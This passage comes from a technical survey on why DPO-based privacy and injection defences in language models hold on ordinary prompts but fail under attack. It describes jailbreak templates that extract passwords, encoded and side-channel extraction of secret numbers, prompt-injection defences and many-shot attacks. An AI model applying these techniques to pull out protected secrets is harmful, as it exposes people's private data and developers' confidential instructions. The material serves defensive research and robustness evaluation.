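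The 8B SecAlign model's tendency to ignore hidden text it should process seems to come more from the choice of preference pairs than from DPO itself. Hermon and colleagues gave the model another round of DPO, with pairs that ranked processing the text above ignoring it, and ignoring it above obeying it. They left editing tasks out of this extra training, yet on those tasks the rate at which the model ignored the hidden text fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the rate at which it obeyed the text fell from 1.1% to 0.7%.

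In an older study, *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested what happens to privacy when the preference data doesn't specifically focus on it. They trained Pythia models of five sizes on general helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, then asked them questions about synthetic personal details. The first version, from April 2024, reports the leakage rates. PPO is the reinforcement-learning method that DPO was meant to simplify.

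| Pythia model | Before | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 17.4% | 0.0% | 27.4% |
| 160M | 10.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| 410M | 34.6% | 44.8% | 10.6% |
| 2.8B | 82.4% | 88.6% | 16.5% |
| 6.9B | 91.7% | 92.9% | 91.1% |

DPO greatly reduced leakage at 2.8B, barely changed it at 6.9B and increased it at 70M. The results for the smallest models are hard to interpret, because a model has to be able to answer the question before it can leak. After PPO, the 70M model had a perfect privacy score but scored 0.0% on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, so the privacy score probably reflects a loss of ability. At 2.8B, the same preference data led to much less leakage with DPO and slightly more with PPO. These models are small and old, and the results show no steady trend with size, so it is unwise to extrapolate from them.

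### Finished models under pressure

Many finished models show a large gap. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces PasswordEval, a set of 500 scenarios in which the system prompt contains a confidential fact and a password. The model should reveal the fact only to a user who supplies the password, and never reveal the password itself.

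They compared direct requests with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. Their main jailbreak was a fixed template that presents the request as fictional and denies that the password rule applies. The table shows failure rates for users without the password, calculated from their accuracy scores, and the share of users with the correct password who got the fact.

| Model | Leaked, direct request | Leaked, jailbreak | Correct password worked, direct request | Correct password worked, jailbreak |
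|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 5.6% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.6% | 49.4% | 58.4% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 59.6% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 2.2% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.4% | 37.8% |
| o3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the gap most clearly. It leaked nothing in 500 direct requests but leaked in three fifths of the jailbroken ones. GPT-4o leaked nothing under the jailbreak, but it also refused most users who had the right password. Only o3 leaked nothing without changing how it responded to the correct password.

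As in the hospital study, these figures compare a weak attack with a stronger one, because asking for a secret without the password is already an attempt to get it. The size of the gap depends on the attack. Sam and colleagues also tried two automated methods of searching for effective prompts, but they ran the searches on Llama-3 8B and reused the resulting prompts on the other models. One of these methods reduced Qwen-3 14B's rate of correct refusals only from 94.4% to 92.2%, while the hand-written template reduced it to 15.0%.

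In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in newer models. They put a random nine-digit Social Security number in a personal assistant's files. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed none of the digits in about 350 direct requests each. The researchers then trained another model to write instructions that ask for the digits in an encoded form. This attack recovered all nine digits from Claude in 52 of 70 trials and from Gemini in 29 of 70. Claude also wrote out the number openly in 69 of its 70 trials, so the attack often overcame its refusal to disclose the number as well as bypassing it with encoding.

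Both experiments show that refusing a direct request is poor evidence of resistance to attack. Sam and colleagues suspect that differences in post-training (training done after the initial training on large amounts of text) explain why only some models resist the template, but they had no earlier versions of the models to compare.

### Secrets that affect other answers

A model passes PasswordEval whenever its output doesn't contain the exact secret, but the secret can still influence what the model writes about other things.

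Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven finished models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story. They then showed the same model two stories written with different secret words and asked which story went with a given word. Five models chose correctly in 64 to 79% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. In one case the secret was "violin", and the story described an old stringed instrument and its bow.

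A stronger instruction, to avoid anything associated with the word, pushed six of the seven models below 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 25.0% of the time, so picking the other story would have been right in 75.0% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but avoided that setting when the secret was "lighthouse" and wrote about a hospital waiting room instead.

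The 420 trials per model are not independent, because they come from only fifteen stories, which make 105 pairs, each tested four times. The published significance tests therefore overstate the strength of the evidence. With another set of words, the effect recurred for most of the models, and four of the five main models scored 60 to 70%. The effect also depended on the task. Short jokes showed no detectable leakage, partly because some models told the same joke whatever the secret was.

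The stronger instruction still had some practical value. When the guesser had to name the word, successes fell from 45 in 210 attempts to 2 in 210. The guesser could detect an influence on the story but could rarely identify the secret word from it.

Numbers are easier to recover. Fairoze and colleagues put a secret number in the system prompts of eight finished models, which refused all 160 direct requests for it. They then asked for things like lists of random numbers. A model told to protect 42 tends to leave 42 out of its lists, and over enough lists the omission becomes noticeable. They measure this avoidance as

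$$1-\frac{P(\text{secret})}{10^{-N}},$$

where $P(\text{secret})$ is how often the secret appears among the $N$-digit numbers the model writes, and $10^{-N}$ is how often it would appear by chance. A score of 0 means the secret appears as often as chance would predict, and 1 means it never appears.

To read the pattern, the researchers collected outputs produced under secrets they had chosen and trained a small language model to infer the secret from the output. With the best of the many prompts and decoders they tried, they recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude. The attacker has to know the length of the secret. For two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, the decoders did no better than chance on secrets of four or more digits.

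Telling a model more firmly to keep a secret can make it leak more. With a one-line instruction, the decoder got 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's digits right, below the 10% expected from guessing. With a long formal confidentiality policy, it got 64% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording.

DPO preference pairs that teach a model to avoid a protected value might also strengthen the pattern that the decoder uses. Fairoze and colleagues compared successive training stages of OLMo-3-32B-Think by measuring how much uncertainty about a two-digit secret remained after decoding. A result of 6.64 bits would mean no leakage, and lower figures mean more. The figure fell from 2.91 bits for the base model to 1.37 for the finished one. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 0.98 bits of the fall and the final reinforcement-learning stage for 0.52, while DPO made almost no difference. DPO with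 pairs written to protect secrets might have a different effect.

### When ordinary wording leaks

A request for random numbers looks harmless, but in the decoding experiment it was part of an attack. Neither a model nor a filter can always detect such an attack from the wording of the request.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) inserts synthetic personal details into legal and medical documents and tests models with six kinds of request, including summarising, paraphrasing and redacting. A request to paraphrase a medical record can cause a leak without any hostile language, because a faithful paraphrase will repeat the patient's details unless the model removes them. Repeating them may be correct if the reader is the patient's own doctor, so the test needs a clear rule about who may receive the information, or it will count some good answers as leaks.

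The benchmark also gives a reason to distrust low failure rates on fixed prompts. Deniz and colleagues compared existing safety tests with newly generated requests for harmful content. On the existing tests, the 1B and 27B versions of Gemma 3 scored within 1.1 points of each other. On the new prompts, the 1B model gave safe responses 93.8% of the time and the 27B model 85.5%. A defence such as SecAlign, which looks nearly perfect on published attacks, could similarly do worse on new ones.

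Showing the full pattern would require testing the same model before and after DPO with both ordinary and adversarial prompts, and none of these experiments does this. TOP-Align covers ordinary prompts and reports a modest reduction in leakage from a very high rate. SecAlign covers adversarial prompts, but its near-total success in defending against fixed attacks is contrary to the pattern. PasswordEval and the Social Security number test show the gap in finished models but don't show that DPO contributed to it. The Pythia results at 70M and 6.9B contradict even the claim that DPO reduces ordinary leakage, since leakage rose in one model and barely changed in the other. For secrets in the context, it is therefore plausible that DPO reduces everyday leakage but fails under attack, but the claim has not been tested as a whole.

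## Explanation one: training prompts do not cover attacks

The SecAlign models, whose training pairs contained attacks, resisted attacks far better than the hospital model, whose pairs contained none. The first explanation attributes this difference to the training pairs. DPO teaches a model to withhold information on prompts like those in its pairs, and attack prompts differ from those in the hospital model's pairs.

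### How a margin shrinks

Two models can have identical margins on every training pair, and so the same DPO loss, but very different margins on an attack prompt. The loss therefore does not favour the more robust model.

The margin on a new prompt depends on how far the changes to the weights carry over. Write $g(x)$ for the direction in which a small change of weights most quickly favours the safe answer over the leaking one on prompt $x$. Each training step on pair $i$ moves the weights along $g(x_i)$, by an amount proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-m_i)$. If the total change is small, the margin on a new prompt $a$ is roughly

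$$m(a)\approx \eta\,\beta^2\sum_i \sigma(-m_i)\; g(x_i)\cdot g(a),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the sum runs over all training steps. (Real training adjusts its steps in more complicated ways, but the dependence on overlap remains.) The product $g(x_i)\cdot g(a)$ is large when the same change of weights helps on both prompts. It is near zero when the two have little in common, and negative when an improvement on the training prompt makes the new prompt worse.

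A training prompt from the hospital records might stop just before the name "Keller". The model computes an internal state at each position from all the text up to that point, and DPO adjusts the weights so that the state at the end of this prompt leads to a mask. If an attacker puts an instruction to restore lost data in front of the same passage, the last 50 tokens are identical, but the state at the end is different because it also reflects the instruction. The earlier adjustment affects this new state only as far as it overlaps with the original one. The model may also begin its answer differently, for example by reprinting the passage, and no training pair covered that kind of answer.

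A partial loss of margin can remove nearly all the protection. At the hospital study's beta of 0.01, DPO divides the odds of leaking by about 150 when the margin is 0.05, but by only 2.7 if the instruction shrinks the margin to 0.01.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, measured whether DPO margins carry over to new data. They counted how often the margin was positive, meaning that DPO had moved the model towards the answer people preferred, and compared this with the accuracy of a separate reward model trained on the same pairs. On held-out data from the training source, the two did about equally well, with the separate model ahead in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, the separate model was ahead in over 90%, and DPO's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. In one test they changed only the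 prompts, training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles, and DPO again did worse than the separate model.

Those drops are too small to justify the claim in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) that DPO performs poorly on prompts unlike its training data. But accuracy only records whether the margin is positive, so a fall from 0.05 to 0.01 does not lower it, even though most of the protection has gone. News articles are also a mild change compared with a prompt written to extract a secret.

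In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence about what happens inside the model. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with the thing to perform it on, and some combinations count as unsafe. They then applied supervised safety training, DPO or unlearning to make the models give an empty answer to unsafe inputs. All three methods made small changes to the weights that mainly affected unsafe inputs. To imitate an unfamiliar attack, they used task words that were absent from safety training but meant the same as words in it. The internal activations for these attack inputs resembled those for safe inputs, so the learned change had little effect on them. They ran similar analyses on Llama models, but the controlled comparison of methods comes from the artificial language.

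### Two ways for safety training to fail

Researchers often trace this explanation to Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two failure modes for safety training.

Competing objectives arise when a prompt puts safety in conflict with something else the model has learned, such as following instructions or continuing text plausibly. In one such attack, an attacker tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The model tends to follow this instruction because it looks harmless, and is then less likely to refuse because refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text.

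Mismatched generalisation arises when safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can handle. For example, a model may have learned during pretraining to read text in an unusual encoding, but its safety training contained only plain requests. It can then understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it.

Only mismatched generalisation is strictly a distribution mismatch. Competing objectives can cause failures even on prompts that safety training covered, because the model was rewarded for goals that conflict. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training objective itself, including its KL term, causes these failures (see the second explanation).

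"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested 30 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the developers' own safety testing. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the plain requests and Claude with none. When the requests were encoded and asked for an encoded answer, GPT-4 complied with 34% and Claude with 38%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its answers were unclear, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding. This is the expected result if the attack depends on a capability that safety training doesn't cover, because GPT-3.5 Turbo appears to lack that capability.

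Claude's response to role-play also suggests that training protected it against the attacks covered in training but left it vulnerable to others. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Claude's developers had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack in the test failed. Claude even refused a harmless request framed as role-play. Yet an attack that combined several other techniques succeeded on 84% of requests. The evidence is indirect, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, because they could not inspect either model's training data.

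The two modes overlap in practice. In the hospital study, a request to recover lost data creates competing objectives because it conflicts with the privacy instruction, but it is also unlike any prompt in the DPO pairs. The attack's success therefore can't show which mode was responsible.

### Four prompts outside the training set

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, trained a defence on attack prompts and tested it on prompts the training had not covered. The attacker tries to learn a statistic about the model's training data, such as the share of patients who are women, without needing any individual's details to leak. To estimate that share, the attacker asks the model to produce many patient messages, labels each as coming from a woman or a man, and calculates the proportion from women.

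Their main test used LLaMA-1 7B, fine-tuned on medical conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women. They trained three models at each share. The defence was meant to make women the patients in 50% of every model's messages, whatever the share in its training data.

For DPO, Huang and colleagues sampled messages from each model using the attack prompts, which were short greetings to a medical chatbot. If too few messages were from women, they labelled those messages as preferred and messages from men as rejected. If too many were from women, they reversed the labels. They also tried GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of outputs, scores them against each other and updates the model. They rewarded messages from whichever gender was under-represented in the current group and stopped training once the share of women was close to 50%.

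They then tried four new prompts on the models trained on whole conversations. Two were light rewordings of the greeting. The other two differed from it more. One was a request to imagine a consultation, and the other was the opening of a story about a visit to a clinic. The first table gives the average distance between the attacker's estimate and the true share.

| Prompt | No defence | GRPO | DPO |
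|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording A | 0.031 | 0.087 | 0.131 |
| Rewording B | 0.072 | 0.103 | 0.169 |
| Imagined consultation | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.087 |
| Clinic story | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.082 |

The second gives the average distance between the estimate and the 50% target, so a lower figure means better steering.

| Prompt | No defence | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording A | 0.136 | 0.071 | 0.034 |
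| Rewording B | 0.135 | 0.091 | 0.068 |
| Imagined consultation | 0.157 | 0.103 | 0.062 |
| Clinic story | 0.134 | 0.081 | 0.067 |

By the first measure, DPO protects the statistic much less on the distant prompts. It adds about 0.10 to the attacker's error on each rewording, but only 0.06 and 0.04 on the distant prompts. By the second measure, DPO protects the statistic almost as much on the distant prompts as on the rewordings. It removes 56% of the gap to the target across the two distant prompts and 62% across the two rewordings, and it does no better on rewording B than on the clinic story.

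The conflict comes mostly from the first measure, which can rise above its value at perfect protection. With perfect steering, the attacker would estimate 50% for every model. The errors would be 0.2 for models trained on 30% women, 0 for those trained on 50% and 0.2 for those trained on 70%, an average of 0.133. Rewording A comes close to perfect steering on both measures. Rewording B's average error is higher, at 0.169, so some models must have missed the 50% target in a way that moved the estimate further from the truth. For example, a model trained on 30% women might have gone past 50%, or a balanced model might have become unbalanced. The larger error looks like extra protection in the first table, but an attacker who knew about the overshoot could correct for it.

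Word counts suggest that DPO overcorrected somewhat. Without a defence, models trained on data with a larger share of women used the word "his" less often, with a correlation of −0.93. After DPO, the correlation was +0.54. The use of "her" still had a correlation of about 0.90 with the share of women, so counting that word could still reveal some information about the training data.

On the distant prompts, the two figures fit a model that stopped partway between the truth and the target, as it would with a smaller margin. Moving a model from 30% women to 50% takes a margin of about 0.085 at the beta of 0.1 used here, while moving it only to 40% takes about 0.044. Huang and colleagues conclude that the defence generalises better to prompts closer in form to the training prompts. The tables support this only weakly, because there are just four prompts and nine models, the undefended error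 already varies almost threefold between prompts, and the overshoot exaggerates the contrast. The distant prompts also only asked for a patient's message in different ways, and did not try to defeat the defence.

### Small changes of wording

If attack prompts shrink the margin, DPO should reduce the odds of a bad answer less under attack than without one. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) provide figures for a rough check in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*. They sent 520 harmful requests to seven open models aligned with supervised training, DPO or RLHF, and varied the system prompt, the attack and an instruction template. The template specifies how the model should begin if it knows the answer and how it should decline if it doesn't. Success rates changed significantly in most comparisons, even when only one of these elements changed.

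The seven models differ in developer, base model and training set as well as alignment method, so the low and stable rates of the two RLHF models, both from Meta's Llama family, can't be attributed to RLHF. Only the two Zephyr models come close to a before-and-after comparison, because one was made by applying DPO to the other. The last column below shows the odds of a harmful answer before DPO divided by the odds after it.

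| Added to the request | Template | Before DPO | After DPO | Reduction in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | 80% | 20% | 16 times |
| Emotional pressure | Yes | 85% | 9% | 57 times |
| Encoding | Yes | 96% | 12% | about 190 times |
| Emotional pressure | No | 49% | 23% | 3 times |

With the template, DPO had more effect under attack than without an attack, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Without the template, its effect under emotional pressure was far smaller. Perhaps the template made refusal easier for the DPO model by giving it words to decline with. DPO's effect depended heavily on a detail of wording, which fits the idea that training constrains the margin only loosely on unfamiliar prompts, but not the idea that attacks reliably shrink it.

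These numbers are limited evidence because they pool 520 different requests and none of them measures ordinary use. Even the row with nothing added uses harmful requests. Encoding never succeeded on the supervised model without the template, so the template may have produced most of the 96%. Two other attacks are unsuitable for the table. One searched for a separate string of tokens for each model, so the two models received different prompts. The other tried up to 100 variations of each request and kept the most harmful answer, but Machado and colleagues report its success rate on the DPO model as 34% in one place and 85% in another, under what appear to be the same conditions.

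### Attacks that raise the reference odds

The main objection to this explanation is that an attack can succeed by raising the reference model's odds of leaking, even when the margin transfers perfectly to the attack prompt. In that case, the training covers the attack as well as it covers other prompts, but the margin is too small to offset the increase in those odds.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, studied an attack that works much like this. The attacker fills the prompt with examples of the unwanted behaviour, and the model becomes more likely to continue it with each one. They model this as updating a belief about which behaviour the text calls for. After $n$ examples, the odds of the unwanted behaviour are

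$$\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{Kn},$$

where $\rho^+/\rho^-$ is the odds before any examples, $P^+/P^-$ is how much better the unwanted behaviour predicts each example than the alternative does, and $K$ measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. Training that only lowers the starting odds divides the result by the same amount for every $n$. If it divides them by 150 and each example raises them by 10%, then 53 examples are enough to undo it.

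Arora and colleagues fitted this formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the starting odds of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. This makes the objection plausible but doesn't prove it for DPO, because Llama's tuning used several methods and because formulas with no Bayesian assumptions fitted the data about equally well. In a separate experiment with small models and artificial data, DPO changed more than the starting odds, and all the formulas fitted worse as DPO training continued.

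The reply is that rising reference odds and a shrinking margin can both contribute, and an experimenter can measure how much each does. Write $L(x)$ for the logarithm of the odds of leaking on prompt $x$, $o$ for an ordinary prompt and $a$ for an attack. The odds formula then gives

$$L_\theta(a)-L_\theta(o)=\big[L_{\text{ref}}(a)-L_{\text{ref}}(o)\big]+\frac{m(o)-m(a)}{\beta}.$$

The left side is the gap after DPO. On the right, the first term is the rise in the reference odds and the second is the loss of margin. In the earlier example, where an attack raised the reference odds from 1:4 to 99:1, the first term is about 6.0. If the margin also fell from 0.5 to 0.1 with beta at 0.1, the second term would be 4.0, or two fifths of the gap.

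Percentage reductions in leakage don't separate the two terms. Under the recovery framing in the hospital study, DPO reduced the matches by only 2.3%, but the margin could have grown or shrunk, depending on how often the supervised model leaked. Suppose each match came from a different prompt. If the supervised model had produced a match on 99% of prompts, the reduction would cut the odds of a match by a factor of 3.4, compared with about 1.4 under the plain prefix, so the margin would have grown. If it had produced a match on 90% of prompts, the factor would be 1.2 and the margin would have shrunk.

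The results under the document framing are clearer. DPO slightly increased the matches there, and both models produced far fewer matches than under the recovery framing, so a ceiling can't have hidden an effect of DPO. The margin apparently didn't carry over in that run, although the earlier doubts about guessed names and a single training run still apply.

To measure both terms, an experimenter would record how often the DPO model and its reference model leak on each prompt, taking many samples when the rate is close to 0 or 100%, because small errors there cause large errors in the odds. The test should also put a harmless instruction of about the same length and form as the attack, such as a request to tidy the formatting, in front of the same text. If the margin shrinks as much with the harmless instruction as with the attack, the cause is the unfamiliar form of the prompt. If the margin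 doesn't shrink with either instruction and only the attack raises the reference model's odds of leaking, wider coverage in training would not by itself close the gap, because the model would still need a larger margin on the attack.

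## Explanation two: the KL penalty controls too little

To gain a larger margin on an attack prompt, a model has to move further from its reference model on that prompt. The KL penalty determines how strongly training discourages such movement, so it is a plausible cause when protection fails. But "weak KL regularisation" can mean two different things. The first is drift, where the penalty fails to hold the model near its reference and training changes outputs that nobody meant to change. The second is closeness, where the penalty, or DPO's substitute for it, leaves the model near a reference that leaks.

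A larger beta keeps the model nearer its starting point. This should reduce leaks if drift causes them, but increase them if closeness to the starting point is the cause.

### Why beta does not limit the margin

The argument for drift comes from Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed that DPO's implicit penalty loses its force when one answer always wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the safe answer $y_w$ can win every time only if its reward $r_w$ exceeds the leaking answer's reward $r_l$ by an infinite amount. The ideal model then has

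$$\frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi^*(y_w)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{r_w-r_l}{\beta}\Big)=0$$

for every positive beta.

The DPO loss on one pair leads to the same place. It equals $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows and has no minimum. Suppose the reference model leaks a name 20% of the time:

| Margin | Loss | Leakage, beta 0.1 | Leakage, beta 1 | Leakage, beta 10 |
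|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.2% | 13% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.007 | almost 0 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 50 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.2% |

With a larger beta, the same margin removes less leakage. But a larger margin always lowers the loss further, so optimisation keeps increasing the margin until training ends.

Privacy pairs are an extreme case because the developer prefers the withholding answer every time. Ordinary preference data can look just as one-sided. If 80% of people would prefer one answer but the developer asks only one person, the dataset will usually record only a preference for that answer.

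Azar and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning avoids this problem partly by accident, because its separate reward model tends to underfit. The reward model therefore gives finite rewards even to answers that are always preferred, and the KL penalty can still counterbalance those rewards.

Their tests used tiny models that chose among three answers, not language models. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO drove the probability of an answer that never won to zero at every beta they tried. Real DPO runs usually stop much earlier. In the hospital study, DPO reduced the 1B model's odds of a match under the plain prefix by a factor of roughly 1.4. At a beta of 0.01, that corresponds to a margin of only about 0.003, so the model was far from the limit in the theorem.

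Early stopping also complicates the predicted effect of beta. The gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, so under plain gradient descent a larger beta at first moves the model further per step. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the steps and remove most of this effect. A smaller beta allows more movement only later in training, because the margin $m$ takes longer to grow large enough to weaken the gradient. Two short runs with different betas may therefore differ very little.

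IPO, the alternative that Azar and colleagues proposed, gives the margin a target. In the notation used here, its loss on a pair is

$$\frac{(m-\tfrac12)^2}{\beta},$$

which is lowest at a margin of 0.5. Beta now controls the final result: in the example above, IPO would settle at 0.2% leakage with beta at 0.1, and at 13% with beta at 1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, describes this target as regularisation that DPO lacks. (It sets the target at 1, which only changes the scale of beta.) For a privacy developer, though, the regularisation has an obvious cost, since it stops training before the leaking answer disappears.

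On a training pair, that developer wants the probability of the rejected answer to fall to zero, the limit that worries Azar and colleagues. Drift can explain leakage only if the unlimited push on the training pairs makes the model behave worse outside those pairs.

### Answers that the pairs leave out

One place for such damage is in answers that appear in no pair. The DPO loss depends on the preferred and rejected answers' probabilities only through their ratio. Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, one of them absent from the data, in which infinitely many models minimise the IPO loss. The same freedom exists in DPO. In this hypothetical version, the pair teaches the model to prefer a mask to a patient's name, while a third answer gives the patient's address:

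| Answer | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask (preferred) | 60% | 89.6% | 20.0% |
| Name (rejected) | 30% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Address (not in the pair) | 10% | 10.0% | 79.9% |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.34 | 1.44 |

Both trained models are 200 times as likely to produce the mask as the name. With beta at 0.1, both have a margin of 0.46 and a loss of 0.49. But Model A leaks about 10% of the time, while Model B leaks 80% of the time, twice as often as the reference model.

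An explicit KL penalty would favour Model A, but the DPO loss is the same for both models. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism of both DPO and IPO, that they control the ratio between two answers' probabilities without keeping either probability near its reference value. IPO's target therefore limits the margin but does not constrain the third answer's probability.

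*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) turns this into a condition on the training data, called global coverage. Write $\mu(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the data source produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The condition requires some finite number $C$ such that

$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for any model $\pi$ that training might produce, over all prompts $x$ that occur in training. No answer may be common in the model but nearly absent from the data. The paper proves that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need this condition for their performance guarantee. Online reinforcement learning can manage with a weaker one, because it samples answers from the model as it trains. If the model starts giving addresses, those answers turn up in the samples and the KL penalty applies to them.

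The hospital pairs fail the condition badly, since each prompt comes with only one masked and one unmasked continuation. The pairs therefore don't rule out a bad solution, though DPO won't necessarily find one. Training also starts from the reference model, and a short run with a small learning rate will probably stay near it.

Even where it applies, the KL penalty can be too lenient. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, proved that it is too weak to prevent overfitting to the preference data, and proposed a one-line change to DPO that regularises with chi-squared divergence as well. One standard form of that measure is

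$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1.$$

If training raises an answer's probability from one in a million to one in ten, that answer adds about 1.2 to the KL divergence but 10,000 to the chi-squared divergence. The heavier chi-squared penalty discourages the model from relying on answers that the data barely cover. Training with this penalty can guarantee good performance if the data cover the answers of one good model, rather than those of every model that training might reach.

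These results all concern missing answers to familiar prompts. An attacker supplies an unfamiliar prompt, which is not among the prompts over which the coverage condition takes its maximum. Even an online method computes its KL penalty only on its training prompts, so the guarantees don't limit what the model does under attack.

### When both answers lose probability

DPO can produce something like Model B. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) describes likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less probable even as the loss falls. The rejected answer's probability falls faster, so the margin grows, and the lost probability has to go to other answers.

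They showed this with a single prompt and one-word answers. After they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, while "Yes" became much more likely. For one-word answers, the push on any other word $z$ depends on

$$W_z\cdot\big(W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\big),$$

where $W$ is the vector that the model uses to score each word. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so the subtraction cancels much of what they share, including their negative meaning. What remains may point towards an unrelated word or even an opposite one.

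For longer answers, they measure similarity with the model's internal states. If $H(y)$ is the sum of those states over the positions in answer $y$, the score is

$$H(y_w)\cdot H(y_l)-\|H(y_w)\|^2.$$

On general preference data, the probability of the preferred answer fell more in groups of pairs with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups.

Their 2024 refusal experiment is the clearest case of DPO weakening the behaviour it was meant to strengthen. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two answers to each request, and marked refusals as better than compliance. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. On the training requests, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

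In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training therefore lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, and some of that probability went to compliance. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores stopped the refusal rate from falling. Adding a supervised term that directly rewards the preferred answer also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less than filtering did. IPO showed displacement too, which is consistent with the point that a target for the margin doesn't determine each answer's probability.

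We can't easily tell from their wording whether privacy pairs carry this risk. Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits between two answers did not predict displacement, so the masked and unmasked versions of a hospital record won't necessarily have a high score just because they share most of their text. Someone would have to compute the score on the hospital pairs. The damage that Szep and colleagues saw at higher learning rates was excessive masking, which ruins the text but doesn't disclose names.

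Displacement also explains the central puzzle poorly. It made models less safe on the requests used in training, whereas the puzzle concerns models that improve on ordinary prompts and fail under attack. Drift could cause that pattern if it made leaking answers more likely only on attack prompts, but the refusal experiment did not test this.

### Staying close to a reference that leaks

The closeness argument also starts from the ideal model, which reweights the reference model's answers by the exponential of reward over beta. If the reward is finite and beta is above zero, this exponential is positive, so any leak with some probability in the reference model keeps some probability in the ideal model, however heavily the reward counts against it.

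This doesn't contradict the result of Azar and colleagues, which relies on an infinite reward difference. An actual language model never reaches an infinite reward difference or a probability of zero, because it converts finite scores into probabilities and gives every possible token at least a tiny probability.

With a fixed difference in reward, the effect of beta is easy to calculate. The table uses a difference of 0.5 and the same hypothetical reference model as before, which leaks 20% of the time on an ordinary prompt and 99% under attack:

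| Beta | Ordinary prompt | Attack prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 97% |

Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.2 leaves leakage on the ordinary prompt at 2% but more than doubles the attack success rate. A developer who checked only ordinary prompts might find 2% tolerable and accept the larger beta to protect the model's other abilities. Szep and colleagues chose 0.01 after 0.1 masked too little. Their choice fits the direction of this prediction, although they did not choose beta by its effect on reworded attacks.

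The penalty for removing leaks is also larger where the reference model leaks more. If that model leaks with probability $p$, removing the leak entirely and sharing its probability among the other answers, in proportion to their existing probabilities, gives a KL divergence of $-\log(1-p)$. This is 0.22 on the ordinary prompt and 4.6 under attack, about twenty times as much. Both values are finite, so a strong enough reward can still make leaks extremely rare. The closeness argument rules out a leak probability of exactly zero, but not one small enough for practical purposes.

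### How a small probability can grow

Even a tiny probability matters if a prompt can raise it, and *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, such a prompt always exists.
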